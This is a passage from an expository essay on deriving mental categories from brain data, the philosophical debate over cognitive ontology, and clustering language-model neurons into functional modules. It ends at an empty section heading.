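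All but two of the maps loaded on the general factor, which was strongest in visual and motor areas. The two exceptions came from experiments in which people pressed a button when they heard a sound. Quah and colleagues accept that the factor partly reflects the visual material in most experiments. A collection with more auditory experiments might produce a different general factor, so adding a "task-general" domain to RDoC on this evidence would be premature.

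The data-driven bifactor model also fitted the 47 held-out maps best on most measures, but tied with the RDoC bifactor model on one. The data-driven model without a general factor fitted unexpectedly badly, and Quah and colleagues could not find an error that explained this. They then tested 36 maps built from Neurosynth coordinates, leaving out the general factor because these maps overlapped too little to need one. Here the data-driven model fitted better than the RDoC model, so the two tests support different versions of the data-driven model.

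The tests are also easier than they sound. Quah and colleagues assigned each new map to the factor whose brain pattern it most resembled, for both RDoC and the data-driven model. This tests whether the patterns are useful templates, and eight templates have more chances to match than five. It doesn't test whether anyone could predict a new task's factor from its description.

*Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models Reveals Reproducible Brain-wide Motifs*, a later manuscript by Quah, Madsen and colleagues, fitted separate models to each of 741 people from the Human Connectome Project. Data-driven bifactor models again did better than RDoC in two separate groups of participants. In the first group, their average error on a standard index was 0.159, compared with 0.207 for RDoC. A good model conventionally scores below about 0.08, so neither describes individual brains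 well. Four recurring patterns appeared in both groups, and people whose activity resembled them more closely did better at working memory and reasoning. The general factor was again high in visual areas, but it was low or negative in motor areas, where it had been high in the earlier study.

Other recent work shows that the number of groups means little by itself. Lett, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Framework for Brain-Derived Dimensions of Psychopathology*, looked for combinations of psychiatric symptoms that correlate with brain structure and activity. They also found six dimensions, but these include eating problems and social fear, and have little in common with Beam's six domains. The dimensions' correlations with brain measures were only 0.14 to 0.26 in test data. Hiersche, Saygin and Osher (2026), in *Connectivity and function are coupled across cognitive domains throughout the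 brain*, predicted activation maps for 33 mental functions from the connections between brain regions. Experts had sorted the functions into seven categories beforehand, and the predictions were about equally good for all seven, so the result gives no reason to prefer these categories to others.

### Which categories recur?

| Study | Input | Method | Groups | Main categories | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
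| Smith and colleagues | 7,342 coordinate-based images | Independent components | 20, of which 10 matched | Visual (3), auditory, sensorimotor, cerebellum, executive, frontoparietal (2), default mode | Match with resting scans |
| Poldrack and colleagues | 605 terms in 5,809 articles | Topic model | 130 | Movement, emotion, hearing, attention, working memory and many narrower topics | Held-out articles |
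| Yeo and colleagues | 83 BrainMap tasks | Two-level probability model | 12 | Numbered components without names | Comparison with 11 and 13 components |
| The 2020 study of existing labels | Published activation results | Overlapping clusters | 4 | Configurations of known brain networks | Variation explained, compared with existing labels |
| King and colleagues | 47 conditions, cerebellum only | Division by response to tasks | 10 | Hand and eye movement, action observation, attention, language, autobiographical recall | Boundaries in new tasks |
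| Nakai and Nishimoto | 103 tasks, six people | Hierarchical clustering | 6 | Visual, auditory, motor, language, memory, introspection | New tasks, but without using the clusters |
| Eisenberg and colleagues | 63 behavioural measures, 522 people | Factor analysis | 5 for tasks | Speed, caution, perception and movement time, discounting, strategy | Real-life outcomes |
| Quah and colleagues | 37 whole-brain maps | Factor models | 8, plus a general factor | Sensorimotor, reward, social, attention, working memory and others | 47 held-out maps and 36 Neurosynth maps |

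Sensory and motor groups appear in nearly every whole-brain analysis, and a language group appears in most. The sensory and motor groups are also the easiest to find, because they follow from the experiment's stimuli and responses. Language has a stronger claim to be a mental category, since it covers both speech and print. But Smith and colleagues found that experiments on written words were associated with a visual network, presumably because people had to look at the words.

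The word "memory" recurs across analyses but mostly names different categories. Beam's memory domain also covers arousal. Nakai and Nishimoto's memory cluster is closer to what other researchers call working memory or executive control, and their analysis places personal memories under introspection. Neither category is a subdivision of the other. The placement of control varies just as much. It has its own network in Smith's analysis, shares a domain with emotion in Beam's, and is split between attention and working memory in Quah's.

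Whether emotion forms its own group depends heavily on the number of groups (k), as Beam's solutions with six and eight domains showed. Emotion is also a prominent topic in Poldrack's text analysis, which formed its groups without using brain activity. Results at different values of k need not contradict each other if the larger k only subdivides the groups found at the smaller one, and this is often roughly what happens. In the topic model, one language topic at k = 10 divided into separate topics for meaning, reading and comprehension at k = 50. Smith's visual and sensorimotor networks also split into recognisable parts when the number of components rose from 20 to 70. A difference in k can explain why one study has an emotion group and another doesn't, but not why the boundary of memory differs between two studies.

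The choice of tasks limits which categories can appear, whatever the value of k. Quah and colleagues had no maps for arousal and regulation, so none of their models could include that category. Nakai and Nishimoto chose their 103 tasks to be as varied as possible, but they still had to decide what counted as variety. A battery with 30 emotional tasks might well have produced an emotion cluster.

The categories also depend on whether groups may overlap. K-means doesn't allow this, while independent components and the Yeo model do. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* describes a topic model that allows overlap and reports ten topics in overlapping parts of the parietal cortex. The topics for visuospatial processing, working memory and general engagement in a task had particularly similar locations. An algorithm that forbids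 overlap would have to assign the shared tissue to only one of them, and a small change in the data could change which one. This probably explains some of the disagreement about control, because its regions are active in many tasks.

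## Can brain data decide which mental categories to keep?

Researchers who derive mental categories from brain activity mostly agree on vision and movement but classify memory, control and emotion differently. Better data might narrow these differences. Philosophers disagree about how much that would achieve, because some doubt that a mental category must correspond to anything distinct in the brain.

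### Splitting, merging and dropping

Revisionists treat a mental category as a guess about a mechanism, a set of parts that work together to produce some capacity. They think psychologists should split a category that covers two kinds of mechanism, merge categories that share a mechanism, and drop a category that has no distinct mechanism. The aim is better prediction, because researchers who treat two capacities as one will be wrong whenever a drug or an injury affects only one of them.

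Memory is probably the best example of a mental category that researchers have successfully split. Brain damage can impair some memory tasks and spare others, and Francken and colleagues note that researchers have used such cases to separate declarative memory, for facts and events, from non-declarative memory, such as skills. They also cite a 2009 comparison of two tasks that psychologists use to study remembering, memorising word lists and recalling a childhood experience, which activated partly different regions. The evidence from brain damage is stronger because it shows that people can lose one ability and keep the other, whereas two tasks might activate different regions just because one is about words and the other is about childhood.

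Klein gives examples of merging and dropping categories in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (2012). Moral decisions consistently activate a set of regions that are also active when people imagine themselves in someone else's position. Klein infers that moral reasoning is a case of this broader social reasoning, so different moral dilemmas place different demands on one network and don't need separate pathways. His candidate for dropping is task switching, which did worst in the study of cognitive control by Lenartowicz and colleagues, although Figdor attributed that result to researchers using the label inconsistently.

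### Anderson's argument from reuse

These revisions would leave most of the old list in place, but the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson expects much more to change. In *Précis of After Phrenology* (Anderson, 2015), he argues that brain circuits that developed for one purpose acquire other uses. Each circuit works with different sets of other circuits at different times, and complex abilities are new combinations of existing circuits. If he is right, there is little reason to expect circuits to correspond to words such as "attention" and "emotion". He wants psychologists to develop a new vocabulary centred on action.

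Hutto, Peeters and Segundo-Ortin (2017), in *Cognitive ontology in flux*, describe how Anderson would use brain data to look for mental categories. Researchers would record activity across the whole brain during many tasks and compress each recording into a shorter list of numbers, a "fingerprint" of the brain doing that task. They would then look for psychological factors that explain why the fingerprints differ. Anderson doesn't expect each factor to be an operation that some region performs, and one region may respond to several factors.

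The fact that different mental categories reuse the same brain regions doesn't by itself show that the vocabulary of categories has to change. English words reuse the same 26 letters, and this doesn't make the words any less real. Reuse does undermine the hope of finding one region for each category, which Viola traces back to phrenology in *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints*. One alternative Viola considers is to accept that each category can involve several regions and each region several categories. The other is to rethink what psychologists and neuroscientists are trying to match.

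*Reply to reviewers* (Anderson, 2016) argues that even a reformed psychology would not match brain structures one to one. So Anderson can't reject the old categories just because they match brain regions poorly, since the new ones would too. He needs the new categories to predict brain activity or behaviour better. Data-driven categories have usually done better than expert ones on such tests, but often by modest margins and in comparisons that favoured the data-driven categories.

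Another objection concerns what the factors are. McCaffrey and Machery (2016), in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision*, argue that Anderson's approach treats abstract products of a statistical method as if they were real psychological entities. A little algebra shows why this is a danger. Suppose two factors, F₁ and F₂, account for a region's activity as aF₁ + bF₂. Now define two new factors, G₁ = F₁ + F₂ and G₂ = F₁ − F₂. Then

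aF₁ + bF₂ = ½(a + b)G₁ + ½(a − b)G₂

so the new pair fits the data exactly as well as the old pair. If F₁ looked like "language" and F₂ like "memory", G₁ would be a mixture of the two, and the fit would give no reason to prefer either description. Algorithms choose between such descriptions by adding an assumption. Independent component analysis, for example, looks for patterns that are as statistically independent as possible, but mental processes may well not be independent.

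Anderson can partly avoid this objection because his factors describe what the brain responds to and don't have to be parts of the brain. But a description of responses is a weaker result than a list of mental processes. If brain damage or stimulation changed F₁ but not F₂, that evidence could help researchers choose between the two pairs.

### Money and jade

Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that the categories of a higher-level science need not match those of a lower-level one. His example was money. Economists have laws about monetary exchange, but people have paid with banknotes, cheques and strings of shell beads, which have nothing interesting in common physically. Nobody thinks economists should therefore stop talking about money. A mental category might likewise have different mechanisms in different animals, or even in one person on different occasions, which philosophers call multiple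 realisation.

Colour vision may be an example. Human eyes have different receptors for different colours. Some cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, have receptors that register only brightness. Francken and colleagues describe how such an animal can still detect a difference in colour by changing the colour of the skin cells that cover its receptors. A revisionist would split "colour vision" into two capacities, but someone who studies how animals use colour to find food might have good reason to keep it as one.

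The philosopher Jaegwon Kim replied to Fodor in 1992 with the example of jade, which is actually two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample a geologist has tested is jadeite, the results are no guide to nephrite. Similarly, if "memory" covers two mechanisms, a finding about one may not hold for the other, which is a reason to split the category after all. The argument doesn't seem to apply to money, because what people will do with a banknote depends mostly on what they expect others to accept and hardly at all on the paper. Some mental categories may be like jade and others like money, and psychologists can find out which by checking whether results from one mechanism also hold for the other.

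William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale gave a different reply in 1999, arguing that multiple realisation looks common because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states in fine detail. If both were described at a similar level of detail, they might match much better. This is a fair criticism of many examples, but it leaves researchers to decide which level of detail is appropriate.

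*Mining the Brain for a New Taxonomy of the Mind* (Anderson, 2015) surveys the debate and presents it as a serious challenge to the supposed independence of psychology from neuroscience. Khalidi defends much of that independence in *Cognitive Ontology* (2023). He treats mental categories as nodes in a network of causes and effects, and argues against reducing them to neural categories because scientists have different grounds for sorting the two. On this view, scientists can keep a category that has no matching brain mechanism if it is part of reliable causal explanations of thought and behaviour.

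Fodor's argument therefore removes one reason for dropping a category, but gives no reason to keep any particular one. Self-control, for example, is a doubtful category even without brain data, because people's scores on tasks and questionnaires that supposedly measure it barely correlate.

### What a region does may depend on its company

Price and Friston wanted to give each brain region a single label, abstract enough to cover everything it does. Klein objects with the example of a diesel truck. Its pistons normally drive the crankshaft, but when the driver uses the engine brake, they compress air and slow the truck. A description that covers both uses, such as "helps control the truck's speed", fits nearly everything under the hood, so it is less informative than saying what the pistons do in each situation.

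Klein proposes the same approach for brain regions, where the situation is the network a region is working with at the time. Reverse inference then uses Bayes' rule with the context C added to every term:

P(M | A, C) = P(A | M, C) × P(M | C) / P(A | C)

Activity in a region can be much stronger evidence for a mental process when the comparison is limited to similar tasks. In an invented example, a region is active in 60 per cent of all tasks that require people to decode letters and in 50 per cent of those that don't. If the prior probability of letter decoding is 0.5, activity raises it only to 0.55. But if the figures are 60 and 10 per cent among tasks with print on the screen, activity raises the same prior to 0.86. Poldrack and Yarkoni consider these narrower inferences feasible, citing Klein.

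Researchers then have to know whether two experiments share a context, and they often disagree. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that an area on the underside of the brain was more active when people looked at faces than at houses, and took this as support for a specialised face module. Alumit Ishai and colleagues examined the same contrast but assumed that people recognise faces and houses by one distributed process, so they attributed the difference to varying demands on that process. Another comparison of faces and houses would not settle the matter, because the two groups disagree about whether recognising faces and recognising houses are two tasks or two versions of one.

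Klein's solution is to treat how psychologists group tasks as a hypothesis. If tasks they consider similar engage different networks, the grouping may be wrong. He would sort out the networks before returning to the question of what each region contributes.

Hutto and colleagues think this doesn't go far enough, because Klein looks for context only inside the brain. Networks can be as hard to interpret as regions. For example, the network most often linked to mindreading (working out what other people think and want) is also active in introspection, recall and reasoning under uncertainty. This also weakens Klein's case for merging moral and social reasoning, because that case relied on a shared network.

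Hutto and colleagues propose that brains may improvise, using the same structures in whatever way suits the body and its surroundings. They call this the Protean Brain Hypothesis. For example, a mollusc slowly treading water can suddenly recruit extra neurons to escape a predator. If the hypothesis is right, researchers would have to look at what the whole animal is doing to know what some brain activity is for. Hutto and colleagues add that people may often understand each other by responding directly, without attributing beliefs or desires. In that case, "mindreading" would be the wrong name for the task, whatever brain scans show.

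Hutto and colleagues present this as a possibility, and concede that researchers may still find brain mechanisms with dedicated functions. Existing results count against a strong version of the hypothesis. Classifiers trained on some people's brain maps can identify which task other people are doing, and King's regions of the cerebellum predicted functional boundaries in new tasks. Neither should work so well if brains improvised each time. However, the participants were lying in a scanner, so Hutto and colleagues could reasonably reply that the same regularities might not hold in a conversation.

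### The problem of circularity

Psychologists designed most of the tasks that people perform during brain recordings to measure the existing mental categories. Burnston, in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that this limits what databases such as Neurosynth can achieve. They index each result by the mental function its researchers meant to study, so every analysis begins with the existing list of categories. Burnston accepts that particular patterns of activity correlate with particular functions, but the patterns overlap and each brain region takes part in many of them. He concludes that the databases offer no specific guidance on how to change the list.

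This goes too far. An analysis can start with the old labels and still find evidence against one of them, as the analysis of task switching did, whatever the right explanation of that result. Clustering can also ignore the labels and separate two tasks that share a label. Klein makes the general point that our assumptions about tasks may be wrong but can still be tested. The real limit is the choice of tasks, because no algorithm can find a process that none of the tasks requires.

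Francken and colleagues describe a deeper circle, which would remain even with an unbiased collection of tasks. It consists of three problems.

The operationalization problem is how to know whether a task measures a given capacity. In the stop-signal task, people respond to a stimulus unless a signal tells them to stop. Psychologists often say that this task and the Simon task, where people must ignore a stimulus's location, both measure response inhibition. But the Simon task is also a standard measure of response selection. The obvious way to find out whether the two tasks measure the same capacity is to check whether they engage the same brain mechanism.

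The abstraction problem is how to know when two mechanisms are the same. People see a picture in visual noise more easily if they know what to expect. Higher brain areas might produce this effect by suppressing the expected information, so that only surprises pass through, or by strengthening it so that it outcompetes the alternatives. These are the same mechanism if described abstractly, since both use predictions to help perception, but they are nearly opposites when described in more detail. No two brains are identical in every detail, so researchers have to decide which differences matter, and their decision depends on the capacity they want to explain.

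The boundary problem is how to know which parts belong to the mechanism. If the expected picture outcompetes alternatives, those alternatives could be part of the mechanism or only its background. In practice, imaging researchers settle such questions by subtracting a control condition, but to choose one they must decide what the task measures, which was the original problem.

Francken and colleagues don't think the circle is vicious. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century scientists studying temperature started with the feeling of heat, without knowing what they were sensing, and improved their concepts and instruments together. Something similar happened with the two accounts of prediction. In 2012 Kok and colleagues used sounds to change what people expected to see, and the results favour the strengthening mechanism for now. Researchers who return to what a task measures may therefore ask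 a better question than the one they started with. Francken and colleagues expect gradual correction of tasks, categories and mechanisms, and reject wholesale reform based on brain data.

The comparison with temperature is encouraging, but tests of self-control have so far not come to agree fairly well, as different kinds of thermometer did. Francken and colleagues also admit that gradual correction could settle on a stable arrangement much worse than some very different one nobody has considered. This helps Anderson's case, because if the best vocabulary is very unlike the present one, small corrections might never reach it, while starting again from data would at least have a chance.

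Burnston's own response to circularity is to stop treating mental functions as things in the brain that explain behaviour. He thinks terms such as "memory" and "attention" are useful hints about which differences in behaviour might affect how the brain processes information. In his view, the processing needed for a particular task explains the behaviour, and there doesn't have to be a fact about which mental function the brain is performing. He therefore thinks neuroscientists should first work on a better classification of tasks. *How to build a cognitive ontology* also develops a task-oriented approach and addresses the arguments of Francken and colleagues, among other problems.

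Some evidence supports this emphasis on tasks, since the type of task explained more of the variation among published activation maps than the supposed mental process did. Focusing on tasks doesn't remove the abstraction problem, though, because someone still has to decide whether an n-back task with faces and one with words are the same task. The advantage of tasks is that their features are observable, so researchers can change one at a time and measure the effect.

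### A microprocessor with a known design

Nobody knows the correct list of mental processes, so there is no way to check a derived list against it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, got around this by studying a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers fully understand this chip, which has 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three video games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*), treated each game as a behaviour and analysed the transistors as if they were neurons.

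Engineers explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by sending numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscientists' methods would lead to this explanation.

| Analysis | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and some stopped only one game | Transistors serve simple functions such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
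| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples shown were not directly related to brightness |
| Average the activity within areas of the chip | Rhythms that differed between areas, much like signals from real brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether past activity in one area helps predict activity in another | Several real influences, but also a false link and a missed one | The two parts of the decoder are independent, and the accumulator (a store for results) affects the registers |
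| Reduce all activity to six components | Some components followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The last analysis most resembles the methods researchers use to derive mental categories. It approximated each transistor's activity over time as a weighted sum of six underlying signals. Jonas and Kording compared these six with 25 known signals in the chip and found strong matches. A researcher who didn't know the chip's design might have taken these matches as evidence that the method was working. Yet the six signals did not reveal the instruction cycle or the hierarchy of parts that carries it out.

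Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains. Brains are noisy, do far more in parallel and, in mammals, have much more specialised parts. The experiment also covered only the start-up of three games, because the simulation was too slow to play them for long, whereas a project like Neurosynth pools thousands of experiments. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one calculation. They also note that their method could find only linear relations and could not represent a hierarchy.

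This makes the experiment a weak test of any method that compares many tasks. But adding more games might not help much. All games use the same registers and arithmetic unit, so dividing the chip by game would still be wrong. To find the part that adds numbers, a researcher would have to suspect that adding was important and use programs that require different amounts of it. The steps of the cycle also alternate many thousands of times a second, so a signal as slow as fMRI would show all of them active in every game.

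The experiment does show that a component can be real and match a known signal without being much use in an explanation. Jonas and Kording had complete recordings and could remove any transistor, so missing data cannot be the whole reason their methods failed.

### More than one good list

An engineer can correctly describe a computer chip as transistors, as logic gates or as an arithmetic unit with registers, depending on what needs explaining. These descriptions are nested, since transistors make up the logic gates, which make up the arithmetic unit and registers. Pluralists about cognitive ontology go further and accept lists of mental categories that cut across each other.

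Joseph McCaffrey and Jessey Wright defended this position in 2022, arguing that different scientific aims may require different ontologies. The philosopher Jacqueline Sullivan supports a more coordinated pluralism. She worries that laboratories use such different procedures that they can't tell whether they are studying the same thing, so several ontologies will be useful only if researchers coordinate their tasks and terms.

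Francken and colleagues accept what they call principled pluralism, the view that categories have to fit real causes, but people can describe those causes in more or less detail for different purposes. Someone interested in behaviour might group the two mechanisms of prediction together, while someone who studies inhibition between neurons would separate them.

Pluralists could defend any category by saying that it serves some other purpose. The best answer to this worry is the requirement that categories respect real causes. A category has to help somebody predict, explain or treat something, and if it fails one test, its defenders should be able to name another that it passes. Francken and colleagues leave open whether one science can permanently keep several lists of categories, and how to compare them.

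Pluralism also makes revision less drastic. In *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, Dewhurst says everyday mental categories are unlikely to map neatly onto the brain, and describes replacing them outright as one option. A pluralist could instead keep them for everyday explanation and use a different set of categories in the laboratory.

I think the most defensible position is to keep different lists of mental categories for different purposes, as long as people say what each list is for. Doctors who want to know which abilities a stroke is likely to impair together need a list that follows the brain closely, and they should usually favor brain data over tradition. A teacher who wants to know which skills improve together needs a list that predicts learning, and may have little use for one that predicts activation. Poldrack and Yarkoni also think there is probably no single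 right answer. Researchers have to fix the purpose and choose the tasks themselves before they can use brain data to decide between categories.

### Which objections apply only to brains?

Some of the difficulties come from how researchers measure brains. fMRI is slow and coarse, and neuroscientists can rarely switch off a chosen part of a healthy person's brain. Better instruments would reduce both problems. Hutto and colleagues' argument is mainly about living bodies that act in their surroundings, so it is weaker for a system whose inputs and outputs researchers can record completely.

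The other objections would apply to any system that researchers sort by its activity. Researchers have to choose the tasks or inputs, and they can only find the differences between parts that those inputs bring out. They also have to decide which differences between mechanisms matter and where each mechanism ends. One part may do different things depending on which other parts are active, and several mechanisms may produce the same ability. Different sets of factors can fit the same recordings equally well. Engineered systems also reuse parts, as evolved brains do. For example, one chip uses the same arithmetic unit in every game it runs.

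## How can a language model's neurons be grouped without using task labels?

Researchers studying a language model avoid the problems of brain scanners, but they still have to decide what to record, what counts as similar and how many groups to look for. These decisions don't require task labels, though each can change which groups appear.

### What a researcher has to choose

The units being grouped are usually neurons, but they can also be sparse-autoencoder features or larger components such as whole layers. Results for one kind of unit may not hold for another. For example, replacing each neuron's activity with a weighted mixture of all the neurons' activities can make obvious clusters disappear, because each mixture combines activity from every cluster. With suitable weights, the mixtures still carry exactly the same information as the original neurons.

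Neurons can be grouped by several kinds of similarity. Two neurons have similar response profiles if their activity rises and falls together across a set of texts. They are co-active if both are often strongly active on the same text, even if their activity differs on other texts. They share an effect if switching off either one changes the model's predictions in the same way. Three neurons that are active on arithmetic could have identical response profiles even if one makes digits more likely to come next, another makes them less likely, and the third has almost no effect. Only a measure of their effects would separate them.

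The algorithm determines whether a neuron can belong to several groups and whether it has to belong to any. Some algorithms replace k, the number of groups, with a resolution setting that controls this number less directly. Researchers also have to choose the texts given to the model and name the groups.

### Twenty tasks in a small network

In 2019 a team of neuroscientists tried this on networks far simpler than a language model. They trained a recurrent network, whose 256 units feed activity back to one another, on 20 tasks, mostly from animal experiments. In some tasks the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus or in the opposite direction, and in others it had to compare two stimuli, sometimes after a delay.

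For each unit and task, the team calculated how much the unit's activity varied across stimuli. They divided each unit's 20 values by the largest one and grouped the units with k-means. To choose the number of groups, they compared each unit's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. This gave about 15 groups, which they switched off one at a time. One group was specialised for the tasks that required an opposite response. Another was active both in comparisons across a delay and in simple perceptual decisions.

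The groups therefore corresponded to steps that several tasks share, although nobody had given the algorithm a list of steps. People hope for this kind of result from brain data. However, the researchers had chosen tasks that were variations on a few themes, so there were shared steps to find.

Networks that perform the same tasks well can still give very different taxonomies, depending on their design. The team trained 256 networks of different designs on the same 20 tasks. Among the networks that learned all 20, the best number of groups ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest values allowed. The activation function, the rule that converts a unit's total input into its activity, had the biggest influence. Most networks whose units had no upper limit on their activity formed more than five groups, while about 80 per cent of those with an upper limit formed only two.

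Later work helped explain why switching off a group of units damages some tasks and not others. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* describes the steps that tasks share as recurring patterns of activity over time. Removing one group of units impaired only tasks with a delayed response, and in those tasks it disrupted the network's activity during the response but not during the stimulus. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* applied the method to networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, and added the reverse test of leaving only one group active.

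### Grouping predictions by their gradients

A language model has no list of 20 tasks to compare its neurons on. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, grouped the model's predictions instead. They conjectured that what a model learns consists of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and that larger models simply have more of them. Suppose the kth most useful skill (k here is a rank, not a number of groups) is needed with a probability proportional to 1/k^(α+1). If a model has learned the first n skills, the error due to the missing ones is proportional to

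Σₖ₍ₖ>ₙ₎ 1/k^(α+1) ≈ 1/(α × n^α)

so average error falls smoothly as n grows, even if the model acquires each skill suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues looked for these skills by comparing gradients. The gradient of a prediction lists how much a slight change to each of the model's parameters would change the prediction's error. If two predictions rely on the same part of the model, adjusting that part should affect both, so their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers measured the angle between every pair of gradients, then grouped the predictions with spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and divides the network where the links are weak.

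The calculation takes a lot of computing power, so they used a model with only 19 million parameters and 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that it predicted confidently and correctly. They excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier phrase, partly because early experiments had failed to group these together. When they sorted the tokens into 400 groups, one group contained cases where the model continued a sequence of numbers. In most groups, the model predicted the same token each time, though usually for a coherent reason.

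The method finds examples of a skill, but not the neurons responsible for it. It also assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which Michaud and colleagues say is probably unrealistic. When they compared models of different sizes, predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes rather than one, which would be expected if several skills contributed to each prediction.

Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data made of 500 known subtasks. The sizes of the groups should have fallen with an exponent of 1.4, but the measured exponent was about 1.1. For the language model, the theory predicted about 1.08 and they measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Since the method was off by 0.3 when the answer was known, this agreement is weak support for the theory. They describe the method as "neither very principled nor scalable".

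*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews later research, much of it on when models learn skills. Some researchers explain the order in which models learn skills by how the skills build on one another, or by how unevenly the training data cover them. Others broke down a model's average error by type of example and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. Their finding supports the idea that smooth progress can hide abrupt steps, but it doesn't show that gradient clusters are the right list of skills.

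### Grouping neurons and texts together

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) group neurons directly, and group texts at the same time. They build a table with a row for each neuron in the model and a column for each text. Each cell contains the average absolute value of the neuron's activation over all the tokens in the text. They then rescale each row to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a positive number means that the neuron is more active on that text than its average across the texts.

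They divide the table into k modules, each consisting of a set of neurons Uᵢ and a set of texts Sᵢ. Every neuron and every text must belong to exactly one module. The activation score is the average of the cells whose neuron and text are in the same module:

ξ = (sum of those cells) / (number of those cells)

Maximising this score alone could produce one huge module and several tiny ones. The balance score discourages that. If |Uᵢ| and |Sᵢ| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module i, it is

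B = k / Σᵢ [1 / (|Uᵢ| × |Sᵢ|)]

This is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes in cells, so one very small module is enough to lower it. The objective is the product ξ × B.

Here is an invented example with four neurons, four texts and k = 2:

| | Sum | Equation | Poem | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Neuron 3 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
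| Neuron 4 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

One possible grouping puts neurons 1 and 2 in a mathematics module with the sum and the equation, and neurons 3 and 4 in a literature module with the poem and the story. Each module has four cells, which add up to 3.6 in the mathematics module and 1.6 in the literature module, so ξ = (3.6 + 1.6)/8 = 0.65. The module sizes give B = 2 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 4, and the objective is 0.65 × 4 = 2.6.

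Neuron 4 stays in the literature module even though its average is 0.2 on the mathematical texts and −0.2 on the literary ones. Moving it to the mathematics module would raise ξ to 6.0/8 = 0.75, but the modules would then have six cells and two, so B would fall to 2 / (1/6 + 1/2) = 3 and the objective would fall to 2.25. No other way of dividing this table into two modules scores above 2.6. In a real model, moving one neuron out of hundreds of thousands hardly affects the balance, but moving a large share of them does.

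There are far too many possible partitions to try them all, so the algorithm alternates between neurons and texts:

1. Start from an ordinary clustering, such as k-means.
2. Keep the texts fixed. Take each neuron in turn and move it to whichever module gives the highest objective.
3. Keep the neurons fixed and do the same for each text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round moves nothing.

No move can lower the objective, but the algorithm can stop at a partition that no single move would improve, even if a very different partition would score higher.

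### What Yu and colleagues found

The method was applied to three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the modules at k = 10 included "Algorithmic Programming", "Mathematics & Physics", "Writing", "Role-Playing" and "Translation & Linguistics". At k = 20, programming had separate modules for "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming", among others, and writing had divided into creative, formal and professional writing. The programming module had the most neurons in layer 23 and the role-playing module in layer 26, while an information retrieval module was concentrated in the first two layers.

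Yu and colleagues then tested whether the modules carry information about the kind of text. They described each text by k numbers, its average activation in each module, and trained a linear classifier to predict which of seven human categories the text belonged to. They compared their method with five standard clustering methods. These are the results for the largest model, using logistic regression:

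| k | Objective (millions) | Best other method | Correct labels (%) | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 60.0 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 16.9 | 75.4 | 73.4 |
| 15 | 13.8 | 7.7 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 81.8 | 79.9 |

The new method leads by large margins on the objective, but it is the only method that maximises that objective, so the margins show that the algorithm works, not that the objective is a good one. Label prediction is a more independent test. All the methods do far better on it than guessing, which would be right about 14 per cent of the time. At k = 10, the new method labels 28 more of the 1,400 test texts correctly than the best alternative does, and it also does best at the other values of k and on the smaller models. But ordinary clustering recovers most of the same information, and Yu and colleagues don't report how well random groups of neurons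 would do.

The balance score strongly affects the modules. If all modules had equal shares of the neurons and texts, B would be proportional to 1/k² and would fall by a factor of 16 between k = 5 and k = 20. For the largest model, it fell from 145.2 million to 8.9 million, a factor of 16.3. The modules must therefore be nearly equal in size, though there is no obvious reason why role-playing should involve as many neurons as programming.

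Human categories also influenced the results through the choice of texts. Yu and colleagues used 1,200 texts from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They included only texts that fit exactly one category. The algorithm never received these labels, but its data lacked texts that combine, for example, mathematics and code. Modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared at every k, which isn't surprising given this selection. The role-playing module is more interesting because role-playing wasn't one of the seven categories.

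A language model read the texts on which each module was most active and then named the module. Yu and colleagues reproduce one set of names, which includes "Short, Direct Queries" and a name for texts in languages other than English. Both names describe what the texts look like, and the neurons might be responding to length or language rather than performing a common function.

The evidence for a hierarchy has a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues compare the modules' names and a two-dimensional plot at different values of k, but don't report how many neurons in the programming modules at k = 20 were also in the single programming module at k = 10.

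They recognise that a neuron may take part in several functions, and say they assign each neuron to one module to capture its primary function. More seriously, they report no ablation, so their results don't show whether switching off the programming module would harm programming more than it would harm writing.

### Testing what the groups do

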